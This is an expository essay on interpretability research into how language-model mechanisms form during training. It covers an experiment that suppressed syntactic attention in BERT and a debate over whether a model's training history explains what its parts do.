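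When the team compared models trained from different random seeds, those with more of this pattern were not better at language. There had been reasons to think the pattern matters, because other researchers had found that it matches grammatical structure and that removing heads that show it does more damage than removing others.

The team trained 12-layer models on books and English Wikipedia, with three random seeds for each setting. They measured the attention pattern by how often a model's heads pick out the correct grammatical link in newspaper text. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test made of pairs of sentences of which only one is acceptable, so guessing gives 50 percent. To date a sudden change in a measure f, they looked for the step t at which this quantity is largest:

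[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

If Δ is 5,000 steps, a score that rises by 1 point in the 5,000 steps before a given step and by 20 points in the 5,000 steps after it gives a value of 20 − 1 = 19.

In the unaltered models, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention pattern appeared abruptly at the start of this stretch and then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and BLiMP accuracy began to rise abruptly. This order held in all three runs, but it did not show whether the models' grammatical ability depended on the attention pattern.

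To find out, the team added a term to the training loss:

L = L_masked + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two. A positive λ penalises the pattern and a negative one rewards it. The table shows averages after 100,000 steps. The team briefly trained each model further on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

| Training | Loss on hidden tokens | BLiMP accuracy | GLUE score |
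|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pattern rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Pattern suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When the pattern was suppressed throughout training, grammatical accuracy did not rise abruptly, and the model ended up worse on every measure. Angelica Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability. The results support a weaker claim, because the suppressed models still chose the right sentence 67 percent of the time, and the team acknowledges that these models eventually found other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty may also have harmed more than grammar, since a word's grammatical neighbours are informative for many purposes and a model that can't attend to them would predict worse in any case. Penalizing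 attention to equally close but unrelated words in a similar way would help separate the two effects.

Rewarding the pattern did not improve grammar and made the loss much worse, so the pattern seems to compete with something else the model needs. The suppressed models gave a clue to what this was, because their loss dropped abruptly at about 6,000 steps, well before the pattern normally forms. The team interprets the drop as the model learning a different strategy, which uses the whole sequence regardless of how far each word is from the hidden one.

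This led them to suppress the pattern only at the start. After 3,000 steps of suppression, it formed earlier and more strongly than usual, and the loss at 100,000 steps was slightly lower. The team chose 3,000 steps because that cut-off gave the lowest test loss of those they tried, and the improvement was no longer significant with longer training. Longer suppression weakened the pattern's later spike until the spike disappeared. Models did worst when the team lifted the penalty while the competing strategy was forming.

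Syntactic attention was therefore not a useless leftover, and the earlier removal of heads had suggested the same. Changing the training also showed that the pattern competes with another strategy early on, and that a model that never develops it can recover part of the ability by other means. Removing heads from a finished model couldn't show this.

### What the present parts settle

The opposing view starts from the fact that a trained model's predictions depend only on its weights and its input. A model that trained for months and a copy of its weights file give identical probabilities for the same input. A head's contribution to a prediction therefore depends on what the weights are now, regardless of how training produced them.

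Definitions of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain neural networks by their internal workings, often emphasize causes within the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires explanations to be causal, falsifiable and about the network "in isolation". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the field as uncovering the causal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour.

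An accurate account of how a head formed can also mislead, because the head's function may change later in training. Three of Pythia 1B's early induction heads had become attention sinks by the end of training.

Part of the dispute is about the word "function". One account in the philosophy of biology defines a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it, so a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. Another defines a part's function as what it now contributes to the abilities of the whole. The objection is correct about function in this second sense, which is what most researchers want to know when they ask what a head does.

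But even when a mechanism's present parts determine the answer to a question, the answer can be hard to find. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes causal relevance, which means that changing a part affects the behaviour, from causal role, which is the operation the part performs. In its example, briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits that receive signals from the region, so its effect overstates what the region itself does. Language models have a related problem, because later parts can partly compensate for a head that researchers switch off, by an amount that varies with the input.

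Switching off heads in a finished BERT model is like the sudden silencing in the finches. Suppressing a pattern throughout training is like the permanent damage, because the network has time to adapt, as the birds did. Recovery shows that the system can work without the part, but not that the part was unused before.

The paper proposes that researchers state what operation they think a part performs and test predictions that rival accounts don't share. This remedy doesn't involve history. It weakens Saphra's inference from her fourth step to her fifth, since researchers can also deal with misleading experiments by running careful ones on a finished model. Studying a part's history can still help researchers choose which rival accounts to test.

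Trott, in *How a model got its weights* (2026), similarly regards causal history as one strand of evidence among several and "by no means a panacea". He and a colleague studied how Pythia models tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, two heads began to attend from "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning at about the time the model's representations began to match human judgments. Trott points out that this timing doesn't show that the heads produce the ability, so the pair tested the heads' function by switching them off at every checkpoint. This hurt performance more than switching off other heads did, but only after the ability had appeared.

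### A different question

Defenders of training history can accept all this and reply that they want to explain how a mechanism arose, not how its parts produce the behaviour. Biderman and colleagues argue that an account of how a behaviour develops can apply to every model produced by the same training process, whereas an account of one finished model covers only that model's weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that interpretability research has mostly described the mechanisms that networks learn, leaving open how and why they form.

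In the three-layer transformers of Musat and colleagues, inspecting a finished model can show that its induction circuit is in layers 2 and 3, but not that the starting weights are the reason it formed there instead of in layers 1 and 2, where it would also work.

The claim in this reply is narrower than some of Saphra's statements. She told Quanta Magazine that people who don't know a model's origins "don't understand why anything works". This is too strong as a claim about what a model's parts do now, though it is hard to dispute as a claim about why the model has them.

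Researchers also have to decide which facts about a model to explain by its training history. Biderman and colleagues note that averaging over random seeds treats the differences between runs as noise. If different heads perform induction in each run, a theory of training can explain why some heads learn to do it, but there may be no explanation for why a particular head did beyond its random starting weights.

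### Three claims in "we watched it form"

Researchers who say they watched a mechanism form may be claiming to know when it formed, what made it form, or what would have formed instead. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

The date given for a mechanism's formation depends on the measure and on the spacing of the checkpoints, as with the published dates for induction heads. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that internal representations become readable before they become causal, meaning that researchers can decode information from a model's activations at a stage when changing them does not yet change its behaviour. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2026) introduces a metric for the later date, when individual features become causally important for a task. Barez and colleagues add that most evidence of early signs is retrospective, because researchers first analyse the finished mechanism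 and then look for traces of it in older checkpoints. This method can miss a precursor that doesn't resemble the final form.

Showing what caused a mechanism to form requires intervening during training. Barez and colleagues describe forked runs, in which several continuations start from the same checkpoint and differ in one factor. Repeating each continuation with several seeds separates the factor's effect from chance, and forking at different times shows when the factor matters. In one such experiment, poor data early in training caused permanent deficits that the same data did not cause later.

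The BERT experiment mainly shows the effects of syntactic attention and provides little evidence about what causes it to form. The exception is the finding that brief suppression made the pattern form earlier.

The cause of a mechanism also depends on what is held fixed. Biderman and colleagues point out that studies of training data often mix two questions: which examples would matter on average if researchers shuffled the data and trained again, and how each example affected this particular model. The answers differ because examples seen late in training have more influence. A document could therefore have helped form the induction heads in one run without mattering much on average.

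The claim about what would have formed instead is the hardest to support, because researchers have to block the mechanism, continue training, and then study its replacement as carefully as the original. The result also depends on what they block, since "without induction heads" can mean different things. Şahin and colleagues' model learned another way to copy when they penalised the induction attention pattern, but mostly stopped copying when they removed the reward for copying.

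Researchers can look for alternative mechanisms by repeating training runs, without blocking anything. Barez and colleagues describe experiments that restarted training from different checkpoints, each time with different random noise. Runs that split early could settle in separate regions of the loss surface, with higher loss between them, while runs that split later tended to reach connected solutions. In such a network, the outcome becomes settled only as training continues. But two connected solutions can still use different mechanisms, so researchers would have to examine the circuits in each run to know whether an alternative had formed.
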